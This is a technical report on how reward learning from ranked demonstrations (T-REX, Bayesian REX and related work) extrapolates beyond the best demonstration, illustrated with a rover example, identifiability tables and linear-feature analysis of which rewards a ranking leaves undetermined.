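# Inductive biases that select among reward extrapolations consistent with the same ranking

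## What is extrapolated when a reward is learned from ranked behaviour?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a program infers the goal of a task from examples or judgements of behaviour because nobody has written the goal down. In one version, a person ranks a handful of recorded attempts from worst to best, and the program looks for a scoring rule that reproduces the ranking. A search procedure then looks for behaviour that scores as high as possible under that rule, ideally behaviour better than any in the recorded attempts. But many scoring rules reproduce the same ranking and disagree about everything beyond the best attempt. Which rule the program learns depends on its design.

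### States, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as they can. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, lays out the usual model. At each time step an agent receives the *state* of its environment and picks an action. One step later the environment moves to a new state and hands back a single number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions: for every state, it gives a probability to each action. A policy, once it runs, leaves behind a *trajectory*, the sequence of states it passed through, sometimes with the actions as well. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. (Many authors also discount, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every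 step of delay. Nothing in what follows turns on this, and plain sums will do.)

Somebody has to supply the reward, and for many tasks nobody can do so with confidence. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and a mild liking for the middle lane, and Abbeel and Ng, who could both drive, did not believe they could state the exchange rates. They therefore assumed a particular form for the unknown reward. A list of *features* φ(s) describes each state in numbers (has the car just collided, is it in the middle lane), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

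r(s) = w · φ(s)

This is a linear reward. It is convenient because the weights factor out of the sum of rewards along a trajectory τ. The return is then w · Φ(τ), where the *feature counts* Φ(τ) are the totals of each feature over the trajectory's steps. A policy's feature counts are the average over the trajectories it produces. Two trajectories with equal feature counts have equal returns under every linear reward in those features.

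The running example is a small rover whose state is described by two features, its speed v in metres per second and its headlight brightness b. A run of ten steps at speed 2 and brightness 2 has feature counts (20, 20). If the weights are 1 on speed and 0 on brightness, the return is 20.

### Why imitation stays near the demonstrator

When no reward is available, a policy can be learned from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, treats each recorded state-action pair as a training example and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. A policy cloned from a clumsy driver will therefore also drive clumsily. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) write in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that the performance of imitation in general is "typically upper-bounded" by the demonstrator's.

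Inverse reinforcement learning looks as if it should escape this, because it infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimises the reward. In most versions it does not escape. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee makes the reason visible in one line. Their algorithm finds a policy whose average feature counts lie within a small distance ε of the expert's. For any weights w of length at most 1, the two expected returns then satisfy

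|w · Φ(policy) − w · Φ(expert)| ≤ ε

They valued this result because it holds for the expert's true weights even if the algorithm never finds them. But the bound also means that a policy that matches the expert's feature counts cannot do much better than the expert, just as it cannot do much worse. This is desirable when the expert is an excellent driver, but a policy that matches a poor driver will also drive poorly.

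A ranking adds evidence that demonstrations alone lack. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) explain that earlier methods look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, while theirs looks for one that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. Their example is a reward that is zero everywhere. It makes all behaviour equally good, so any demonstrations count as optimal, and an algorithm that only tries to justify them cannot rule it out. Ranking just one run strictly above another is enough to eliminate this reward.

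The problem also arises outside such degenerate cases. Brown, Goo and Niekum show that in some tasks a learned reward can make the expert's policy optimal yet give equal returns to two inferior policies, one far worse than the other. If a ranking includes runs from both of those policies, a reward that fits it must give them different returns. A ranking therefore carries information about what changes as behaviour improves. If the rover's runs get better as it speeds up, an even faster run might be better still.

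The *demonstrated frontier* is the best behaviour in the ranked set, and *reward extrapolation* means using a learned reward to score behaviour beyond that frontier. Brown and colleagues distinguish two standards of success for a policy trained on that reward. Its expected return under the true reward may exceed the average return of the demonstrations, or the return of the best one. Only the second, stricter standard requires going beyond the frontier. Checking either standard requires the true reward, which researchers have in a video game with a score but a person teaching a robot at home generally does not.

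### T-REX step by step

The method in the 2019 paper by Brown, Goo and colleagues is called T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation. It is a good example because it is simple and later methods reuse its parts.

T-REX starts from m trajectories, τ₁ to τₘ, ranked from worst to best. The trajectories have no scores, and T-REX does not require the demonstrator's actions, only the states (in a video game, the frames on the screen). The Atari experiments used twelve trajectories per game, which gives 66 pairs to compare.

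Sixty-six comparisons are few for training a neural network, so the program generates more from short snippets of the trajectories. It draws two trajectories at random and cuts a snippet of equal length from each, 50 steps long in the simulated robot tasks and between 50 and 100 frames in most of the games. It labels the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, because the lower-ranked trajectory sometimes contains the better snippet. Brown and colleagues accept this noise to get 5,000 or 6,000 training pairs.

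A neural network then maps each state s to a number, the predicted reward r(s). The sum of these rewards over a snippet τ is the snippet's predicted return, J(τ).

To connect predicted returns with the labels, T-REX uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for data from paired comparisons, and which is also at bottom the model behind chess ratings. It turns the two returns into a probability that the second snippet is the better one:

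P(τⱼ better than τᵢ) = exp J(τⱼ) / (exp J(τᵢ) + exp J(τⱼ))

Dividing through by exp J(τⱼ) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = J(τⱼ) − J(τᵢ). This is the logistic function of the difference in returns, and the difference is all that matters. Equal returns give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 gives about 0.88, and a deficit of 2 about 0.12. Training adjusts the network to make the given labels probable, which means lowering the cross-entropy loss

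L = − Σ log [ exp J(τⱼ) / (exp J(τᵢ) + exp J(τⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over the training pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. A pair that the network puts in the right order by a wide margin adds almost nothing to L, and a pair in the wrong order adds roughly the size of the error. Note that no single state ever receives a label. The labels concern sums over whole snippets, and how the credit divides among the states inside them is left to the training.

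The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The designers fix the reward network and use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a policy to maximise its output, with no further human feedback. The policy outperformed the best demonstration on most of the tasks, but not all.

The loss depends only on the reward network's output on demonstrated states. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted return, and if that behaviour lies outside the demonstrated range, the policy moves there. The method may well end up using the reward in a region where it was never fitted.

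*TROFI* (2025) applies the same recipe to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed store of data without fresh trials. It uses the same loss, also trains on partial trajectories, and needs a ranking for only part of the data.

### Where the order comes from

T-REX can learn from a ranking from any source, and it was tested with several. Most of the experiments sorted the runs by their true scores, which tests the method cleanly but avoids the difficulty of getting a correct ranking. In others, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of game videos and picked the better performance, with six labels for each pair. The majority choice agreed with the true scores on 59 to 88 per cent of the pairs, depending on the game.

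More surprisingly, they did without a judge. For the robot tasks they took runs that a PPO learner had produced in the course of its training and ranked them by date, earliest first. The assumption is that a learner improves with practice, so that later attempts are better ones. (Brown, Goo and Niekum found yet another source, adding noise to a policy so as to make it worse on purpose.)

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), an observer sees a learner's successive policies and tries to recover a reward that explains each update. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an observer can find out under two models of the learner, both without T-REX's assumption that each later run is better.

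One model is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero over time. In general, the observer can recover only the learner's preferred action in each state. The proof uses a learner that repeats one action forever. This learner has no regret whether that action is the only one with any value or all actions are worth the same, so its behaviour doesn't show which is true.

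The other model is a Boltzmann-rational learner, which picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. The observer can infer from the frequencies of the inferior actions how much worse they are, and can estimate the whole reward, up to a constant, with an average error that shrinks as the record gets longer. This result is much stronger, but the guarantee for a state starts only when the learner has tried every available action there at least once. If the observer stops watching before the learner has tried the faster speeds, the guarantee does not cover those speeds. The order of a learner's attempts can therefore replace the judge, but it gives the observer no certainty about behaviour that the learner never reached.

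### One ranking and several rewards

Suppose that an operator shows the rover driving at constant speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s and ranks the runs in that order, with 3 the best. The rover can drive at anything from 0 to 8. Call a reward *consistent* if its returns put the ranked trajectories in the given order. Here are three candidates, with the reward that each gives per step:

| Speed v (m/s) | Reward A: v | Reward B: v − v²/8 | Reward C: min(v, 3) |
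|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shown) | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 (shown) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 (shown) | 3 | 1.875 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

All three rewards are consistent with the ranking. Under A, faster is always better, so the best speed is 8. Under B, the best speed is 4. Someone might write B if wear or the risk of a crash grew with the square of the speed. Under C, speed stops mattering at 3, so all speeds from 3 to 8 are equally good.

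The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine which of A, B and C to choose. A and C have the same value at every demonstrated speed, so their losses are identical. B's loss is slightly higher before any rescaling. If each run lasts ten steps, the three comparisons give a total loss of about 0.0001 for A and about 0.025 for B, because the returns under B are closer together. Multiplying B by ten reduces its loss far below A's but leaves its best speed at 4. Multiplying A by ten would lower its loss too. The loss depends on the gaps between returns, and rescaling a reward changes those gaps without moving its optimum.

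Learning A when the operator wants B is worse than learning B when the operator wants A. In the first case, the rover drives at 8, where B gives zero reward, the same as for a parked rover and less than for the worst of the three demonstrations. In the second case, the rover drives at 4 when the operator would prefer 8, so it gets half of the available reward, which is still more than any demonstration got. If the program learns C, the final speed depends on arbitrary details of the optimiser, because C rewards 3 and 8 equally.

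The ranking also leaves open which quantity the reward depends on. In the three runs the headlights were at brightness 1, 2 and 3, so a reward equal to b gives the same returns as A on all the evidence and explains the ranking equally well. Under this reward speed is irrelevant, and a parked rover with its headlights turned up earns a high return. A, B and C all depend on speed and differ in how its value continues past 3, while the headlight reward depends on a different quantity. Asking the operator to compare the same three runs again would not help with either ambiguity. A slow run with bright lights would help distinguish speed from brightness, but only a run faster than 3 would help choose among A, B and C.

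A learning program still returns a reward, so something other than the data has to make the choice. This is called *inductive bias*, where "bias" does not imply prejudice or error. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the word's meanings, quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that consistency alone can never choose among the generalisations that fit, so a learner without bias could not go beyond its examples. The review warns that at least one of the generalisations that fit the data is wrong about every new case, and that a learner that picks it may be worse than one that declines to predict. For the rover, a reward that rises with speed up to 3 and then falls is consistent with the ranking, but if A is the true reward, it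 puts every pair of speeds above 3 in the wrong order.

In learning from rankings, an inductive bias is whatever makes a method choose one reward over another when both are consistent with the ranking. This report compares five kinds. The most visible is the choice of features. A linear reward whose only feature is speed can be A, up to scale, but never B, which also needs v² as a feature. With a neural network, the designer leaves that choice partly open, and the shape of the reward above 3 m/s depends on the network's architecture and on how training changes its weights. Regularisation, meaning the penalties and training tricks that keep a network from fitting its examples too closely, can affect which of several equally well-fitting rewards is learned, for instance by changing how credit is divided between speed and headlights. Designers may also train several reward models and combine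 them. Such an *ensemble* could contain something like A, B and C, and a rover that follows the average of their predictions will drive differently from one that follows the lowest. The last kind of bias comes from how the ranking was made, because that decides which features rise and fall together with rank. If the operator had left the headlights at one setting for all three runs, brightness could not have explained the order.

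## How many different rewards fit the same ranking?

Infinitely many rewards fit any finite ranking, for two reasons. Some rewards rank every possible run the same way, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. Others agree on the runs the operator has ranked but disagree about a run the operator hasn't been shown, such as one with a rover moving at 5 m/s. Extra comparisons of the right kind remove only the second sort of ambiguity.

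### What endless comparisons leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what remains unknown about the true reward even with unlimited data. They treat a data source as a function f from the true reward to everything an observer could ever learn from that source. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can separate R₁ from R₂. The *invariance partition* of f divides the space of all rewards into blocks, with two rewards in the same block when f gives the same output for both. A learner with unlimited data finds the right block but has no evidence about which member is the true reward.

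Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Reward A, which equals the rover's speed, always produces the same ranking as a reward of twice the speed. Both also have the same best speed, so either works for choosing a policy. In general, the ambiguity is harmless if all rewards in a block lead to the same answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same two steps for tasks with several objectives. It first finds the rewards that produce the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees hold for all of them.

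For comparisons of trajectories, the results depend on what the judge compares and whether the judge makes mistakes. "Noisy" here means that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known reliability β.

| What the judge compares | Mistakes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of every length | Noisy | Only the reward of steps that cannot occur |
| Complete runs | Noisy | Shaping, and the reward of unreachable steps |
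| Fragments of every length | None | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
| Gambles over complete runs | None | Scale, shaping, and the reward of unreachable steps |

Shaping, short for *potential shaping*, assigns a number h(s) to every state s and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run, these additions cancel except for −h at the starting state. If h is equal in all starting states, every return shifts by the same constant, so no comparison changes and the best policy stays the same. Shaping is therefore harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

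A program can learn less from a judge who never errs (the third row) than from one who sometimes does. The perfect judge gives the same answers for a reward and for any positive multiple of it. In some environments, the answers also stay the same under any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero, even though such a change can alter the best policy.

### Why mistakes carry information

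Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers the better of two runs with a probability P that depends on the gap d between their returns. Turning the formula round gives the gap:

d = (1/β) · ln( P / (1 − P) )

The rate of mistakes therefore measures the size of the gap. For single steps of the rover with β = 1, if A is the true reward, the operator picks 2 m/s over 1 m/s in 73 per cent of trials, and 3 over 2 equally often. If B (v − v²/8) is the true reward, those rates are 65 and 59 per cent. An operator who answered each question thousands of times would reveal which reward was right, but one who never erred would rank 3 above 2 above 1 in either case. The order is called *ordinal* information, and the sizes of the gaps are called *cardinal* information.

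*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where a ranking of outcomes does not determine which action is better. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action wins some positive reward half the time and loses 10 the other half. If the win is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is better. If the win is worth 9, it earns −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. The judge could settle which action is better by comparing the gamble itself with the safe outcome.

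The judge's mistakes would also reveal how much the win is worth, but only after many comparisons. With β = 1, the judge would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were worth 9. The theorems need to assume infinite data because mistakes can be this rare.

A ranking can narrow down the reward more than this example suggests, because the judge ranks runs by their summed rewards. Suppose the operator compares a steady run of ten steps at 2 m/s with a mixed run of five steps at 1 m/s and five at 3 m/s. Under A, both runs return 20. Under B, the steady run returns 15 and the mixed run 13.75. A clear preference for the steady run therefore rules out A, even if the judge's choices contain no noise. The third row of the table varies between environments because the ranking constrains the gaps between rewards more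 tightly when the judge can mix and lengthen runs more freely.

Calculating reward differences from noisy judgements requires many judgements of the same pair, and mistakes that follow the assumed curve. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets of judgements about language models usually contain only one comparison per pair, which gives no frequency. They add that people would almost always choose a text without an obvious spelling error, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the frequencies would make the two improvements look equally important. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, they also asked five people per pair how much they would pay to have the better one. The Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution for these values, but the actual distribution was more peaked, with thinner tails.

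Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) also object, in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, that the program needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how noise relates to strength of preference. If the judge picks one option 75 per cent of the time, the usual exponential form implies that the two options' values differ by about 1.1. A linear form, which also belongs to the Bradley–Terry family, makes the probability of picking an option proportional to its value, so the same 75 per cent implies that one value is three times the other.

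T-REX is in a worse position because a strict ranking contains no frequencies, since each pair of runs appears in one order only. The trained network still assigns definite gaps to the runs, because the loss rewards wide gaps, but the sizes of those gaps depend more on the training than on the judge. The snippet labels do vary, but only because they depend on which run a snippet came from, and there is no reason to expect that variation to follow the logistic curve.

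### Summed reward or regret

Everything so far assumes that the judge compares sums of rewards. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping from a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad happens in it, but they suspect most readers would prefer the second.

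Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*. The regret of a step is the best return available from the current state minus the best return still available after the chosen action. The regret of a clip is the total over its steps, so perfect play has zero regret, however unlucky the outcome. They prove that unlimited comparisons by regret, covering every possible clip of a given length, determine the set of optimal policies, whether or not the comparisons contain mistakes. Comparisons by summed reward do not always determine this set. They fail in the gamble, and they fail for single-step clips, which carry no information about the discount factor.

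A third exception concerns T-REX, which trains on snippets of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both snippets' sums by the same amount, so neither the preference between them nor the loss changes. Skalse and colleagues get a stronger result for noisy fragments because their judge also compares fragments of different lengths. The constant can still change which behavior is best. If every step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes the reward 1 per step, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. In a game that ends when the player dies, the constant determines whether merely surviving increases the total reward. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They did this to reduce problems of scale, but it also made the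 reward for every additional step positive.

A few extra comparisons can supply the missing information about the constant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), added 50 pairs of clips with computer-generated labels to each of its datasets. The summed-reward model then led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset.

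Knox and colleagues also tested the two models on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid of roads. The regret model predicted their choices better and led to better policies. But it assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful for tasks that nobody available can do well. The two models also make the same predictions when both runs start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Regret therefore changes what can be learned from snippets much more than from a ranking of complete runs.

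### When the ranking stops at the frontier

In all of these theorems, the judge compares every possible run, including the best one, so there is no need to extrapolate beyond the ranked runs. A real ranking covers only some of the possible runs, and those it leaves out may be better than any it includes.

Suppose the operator gives the program the exact return of every run at every speed up to 3 m/s, which is far more information than a ranking. These returns distinguish A from B but not A from C, because A and C differ only above 3 m/s. Distinguishing those two requires data from above 3 m/s, not more precise data from below it. Steps above 3 m/s are like the unreachable steps in the table, whose rewards can take any value. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a reward learned in one environment and used in another where the agent can reach very different states. They write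 that the reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm".

This happens in practice. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which keeps many candidate rewards instead of one, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They trained it on the twelve Atari runs per game from the T-REX experiments. In Breakout, where the player knocks out layers of bricks with a ball, the best of these runs scored 32, and a policy trained on the most probable reward averaged about 400. But this policy looked very risky under the candidate rewards. They suggest this is likely because no demonstration had hit the top layers, so the ranking could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones.

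In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of rewards that satisfy all the feedback the *feasible set*. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They instead choose the policy whose worst-case loss across the set is smallest. The size of that loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the reward's intended use.

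If A, B and C, each scaled to a maximum of 1, are the only candidate rewards for the rover, the safest speed is 6 m/s. It earns three quarters of the maximum under A and B and all of it under C, so the worst loss is one quarter. A fourth reward that equals A up to 3 m/s and drops to zero above it also fits the ranking. Including it lowers the safest speed to 3 m/s, which earns only three eighths of the maximum under A, so the worst loss rises to five eighths. A cautious program that excludes no reward that fits the ranking therefore returns to the best demonstration. To go beyond that demonstration, it has to rule out rewards like the fourth, and the ranking provides no basis for doing so.

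### Counting the constraints on a linear reward

With a linear reward, the ambiguity has a shape. If one run ranks above another, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) > 0

where Φ is the vector of feature counts. The weights that satisfy this fill half of the space, on one side of a plane through the origin. Each comparison supplies one such *half-space*, and the consistent weights are those that lie in all of them.

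Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX, a method that makes a ranking by adding noise to a policy. Proposition 1 in their paper shows that a reward can explain an expert's choice and still miss a large difference between two worse ones. The proof uses a single decision with three outcomes. A learned reward of 1, 0 and 0 explains why the expert picks the first outcome, even if the true rewards of the other two differ enormously. Missing that difference does no harm until the environment changes and the first outcome is no longer available.

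Proposition 2 measures ambiguity by the volume of the region of weights w, with length at most 1, that fit the data. By this measure, a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowledge of the optimal policy alone. This is true almost by definition, since such a ranking includes every comparison between the optimal policy and another, and further comparisons cannot enlarge the region. But the proposition does not show that twelve ranked runs by a mediocre player leave less ambiguity than one optimal demonstration, because it assumes a ranking of every policy, including the optimal one. The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In small grid worlds, Brown and colleagues found that Bayesian REX with more than five ranked, suboptimal runs did about as well as a standard Bayesian method with the same number of optimal runs.

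Corollary 1 says how fast the volume shrinks. To remove x per cent of the ambiguity it is enough to have

k = log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) )

random half-spaces. For 99 per cent this gives 6.6, so about 7 comparisons. For 99.9 per cent it gives 10. The derivation supposes a finite number of candidate rewards, nearly all of them wrong, and draws the half-spaces uniformly from all that the true reward would produce. Each one removes half of the wrong candidates that remain, so after k draws a fraction 1/2ᵏ is left.

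This formula does not depend on the number of features, which is a reason to doubt it. With two features, the possible directions of w form a circle, and we can calculate the surviving share exactly. If the half-spaces are random but always contain the true weights, an average of 1/(k + 1) of the circle remains after k comparisons. Seven comparisons therefore leave an eighth on average, and removing 99 per cent takes 99 comparisons. The halving assumption fails because the surviving weights get closer to the true weights, so a random comparison seldom separates them.

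With 64 features and only a few comparisons, halving is close to correct, but the remaining volume is a poor measure of how much the comparisons narrow down the reward. For example, seven comparisons that each fix the sign of a different weight leave 1/128 of the volume, less than 1 per cent, consistent with the corollary, yet the other 57 weights can still be positive or negative.

Bayesian REX represents each game screen by 64 learned features and models the reward as a linear function of them, so it has 64 unknown weights. Its twelve ranked runs give 66 pairwise comparisons. In a strict ranking, however, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55, which therefore rule out no additional rewards. For example, if run 3 beats run 2 and run 2 beats run 1, adding the two inequalities gives the one for run 3 over run 1.

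Eleven inequalities constrain w in at most 11 directions, so the weights can still change in at least 53 independent directions without altering the return difference between any two of the twelve runs. Exact scores in place of ranks would help very little, because twelve returns give twelve equations, which still leave at least 52 directions free. For 11 random half-spaces, Corollary 1 would give a 99.95 per cent reduction in ambiguity. The free directions do no harm if the new policy varies the features only in ways the demonstrations did. Otherwise, they can determine whether its predicted return is high or low, and some other part of the method has to choose among the remaining weights.

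Ranked demonstrations can fall well short of even 11 useful directions, because the constraints they impose are not random half-spaces. The rover's three runs have feature counts (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30). Each neighbouring pair differs by (10, 10), so the whole ranking supplies one constraint, that the weights on speed and brightness have a positive sum. The Atari runs came from successive stages of a single learner, and many aspects of a learner's play change together as it improves. Across four partly trained policies for the shooting game Beam Rider, which Brown and colleagues used for evaluation, the average score rose from 481 to 2,587 and games lengthened from 1,373 steps to 2,965. Ranking those four would not show whether shooting or surviving earned the reward. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues concede that nobody can sample random half-spaces of the true reward in practice,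 and they propose using noise to get more varied runs.

Cutting runs into snippets is another way to get variety. Each pair of snippets has its own difference in feature counts, which need not be a combination of the 11 differences between whole runs, so 6,000 pairs could in principle constrain all 64 directions. But snippets also introduce wrong labels. With enough of these, no weights satisfy every inequality, and training produces weights that satisfy only some of them and may not even reproduce the original ranking.

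Brown and colleagues reduced the problem in the Atari games by never letting the snippet from the better run start earlier than the snippet from the worse one. They found that this worked better than sampling snippets freely. The rule avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the late stages of a bad one, but they note that it also encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on. That is an assumption about the task that the ranking did not contain. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained with a reward learned from short snippets scored no points, so they went back to full runs with some of the frames left out. They used 2,000 pairs, but these came from the same twelve runs, which allow only 66 distinct pairings.

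## Which extrapolation does a linear feature reward favour?

A linear reward, w · φ(s), continues every trend at a constant rate. One more unit of feature i always adds wᵢ to the reward, even beyond the range covered by the ranked runs. If the rover earns one point more at 3 m/s than at 2 m/s, it also earns one point more at 8 m/s than at 7 m/s. The reward therefore can't level off or reverse direction as a feature increases.

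The optimum therefore lies at an extreme of the achievable feature counts. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) describes these counts geometrically. Each deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in a given state, is represented by a point given by its average feature counts. Random mixtures of these policies fill the space between the points, forming a solid with flat faces and corners. A linear return rises steadily in one direction across this solid, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, or along a whole edge or face if there is a tie.

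If speed is the rover's only feature, a ten-step run has a feature count between 0 and 80, and there are only two corners. The ranking makes the weight positive, so the best speed is 8 m/s. No positive weight, however small, would pick 4. If brightness is a second feature that the rover can set independently, the achievable counts form a rectangle, and the optimum jumps between its corners. A brightness weight of 0.01 turns the headlights fully up and a weight of −0.01 turns them off, although the two rewards are almost the same. (Extreme feature counts need not look extreme on the road. If driving faster causes more collisions, and collisions have a negative weight, the best corner may be a moderate speed.)

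### The feature list decides which shapes are possible

Suppose the designer adds v² as a feature. The points (v, v²) lie on a parabola, and every point of a parabola is a corner of the region it encloses, so any speed can now be the best under some choice of weights. Weights of 1 on v and −1/8 on v² give reward B, which peaks at 4 m/s.

But the ranking does not determine those weights. Preferring 2 m/s to 1 requires w₁ + 3w₂ > 0, and preferring 3 to 2 requires w₁ + 5w₂ > 0. If w₂ is negative, the reward peaks at w₁ / (2|w₂|), which must be above 2.5 to satisfy the second inequality. Any best speed above 2.5 m/s is therefore consistent with the ranking, even 2.6, which is slower than the best demonstration. With one feature, only 8 m/s was consistent with it. Reward C, which stops rising at 3, needs another feature, such as min(v, 3). Most of the bias of a linear reward therefore comes from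 the choice of features, and the person who lists them may not notice they are making that choice.

Distance to a target is an easy place to make this mistake. Suppose the rover should stop at a charging post 10 metres along a track. Three runs of equal length approach at the same speed and stop at 4, 7 and 9 metres, and the operator ranks the closest one best. The designer could use the signed distance to the post, 10 − x, or the absolute distance, |10 − x|. With a weight of −1, the rewards are:

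| Position x (m) | Signed distance | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (shown) | −6 | −6 |
| 7 (shown) | −3 | −3 |
| 9 (shown) | −1 | −1 |
| 10 (the post) | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | −2 |
| 30 (end of track) | 20 | −20 |

All three runs stay on one side of the post, so both rewards give each run the same return. The rewards also match over the last metre, between the frontier and the post, so a small extrapolation is correct under either. Past the post, the signed reward adds a point for every metre of overshoot, so the best place to stop under it is the end of the track. A simulated feeding robot in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) learned this kind of reward for the distance between spoon and mouth. A fourth run that stopped at 12 metres, ranked below the one that stopped at 9, would reveal the error, because no weight on the signed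 distance fits all four runs.

### When a feature is missing

A feature list can also leave out something that matters. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) give the example of a corridor of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right end and stays there. Its mirror image goes to the left end and has the same feature count, so a learner that matches the expert's counts may end up with the worst policy. The teacher gets a better worst-case result by demonstrating a mediocre policy that stays near the middle.

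Haug and his co-authors call their measure of this danger the *teaching risk*. They scale the true weight vector to length 1. The teaching risk is then the length of its component in the directions in which the true features can change without changing the learner's features. If the risk is zero, matching the learner's features is safe. Otherwise, the possible loss grows in proportion to the risk.

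That result concerns a learner that imitates. A program that optimises may do more damage, because changing the missing features can raise its score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which a person values several attributes and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot optimises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The authors prove that if the optimisation converges, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an ignored attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher.

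In the paper's example of a recommendation system, the proxy includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The theorem relies on assumptions that will not hold everywhere, notably that all attributes compete for resources, and it does not require the proxy to be linear. But a linear reward is particularly vulnerable to this problem because each additional unit of an included feature adds the same amount of reward, so sacrificing omitted features to get more of it always increases the reward.

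### Features that never varied

If all the ranked runs have the same count of a listed feature, that count cancels in every difference Φ(better) − Φ(worse), so any weight on the feature fits the ranking. The program still returns a weight. A method that prefers small weights, for example, will set it to zero.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with an example. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with no lava, but the robot later encounters some. Every weight on lava produces the same behaviour on the test maps, so her tests could not have revealed a wrong one. Alice wrote this reward by hand, but a ranking of behaviour on maps without lava would leave the same weight undetermined.

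Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the context of the maps she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write down a reward w̃ if it leads to good behaviour on those maps:

P(w̃ | true weights w) ∝ exp(β · w · Φ̃)

Here Φ̃ gives the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ on the training maps, and β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. Because the lava count in Φ̃ is zero, Alice's choice of w̃ leaves the robot as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start.

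A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still plan a path through it. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, a short path of 4 steps crosses two lava cells, and a detour takes 10 steps. If the lava weight is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, its average is 0, so the short path has an expected return of −4, which is better than the detour's −10. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors point out that planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. They therefore choose the path with the highest worst-case return across a set of sampled weights. The short path's worst case is −24, at a lava weight of −10, so the robot takes the detour.

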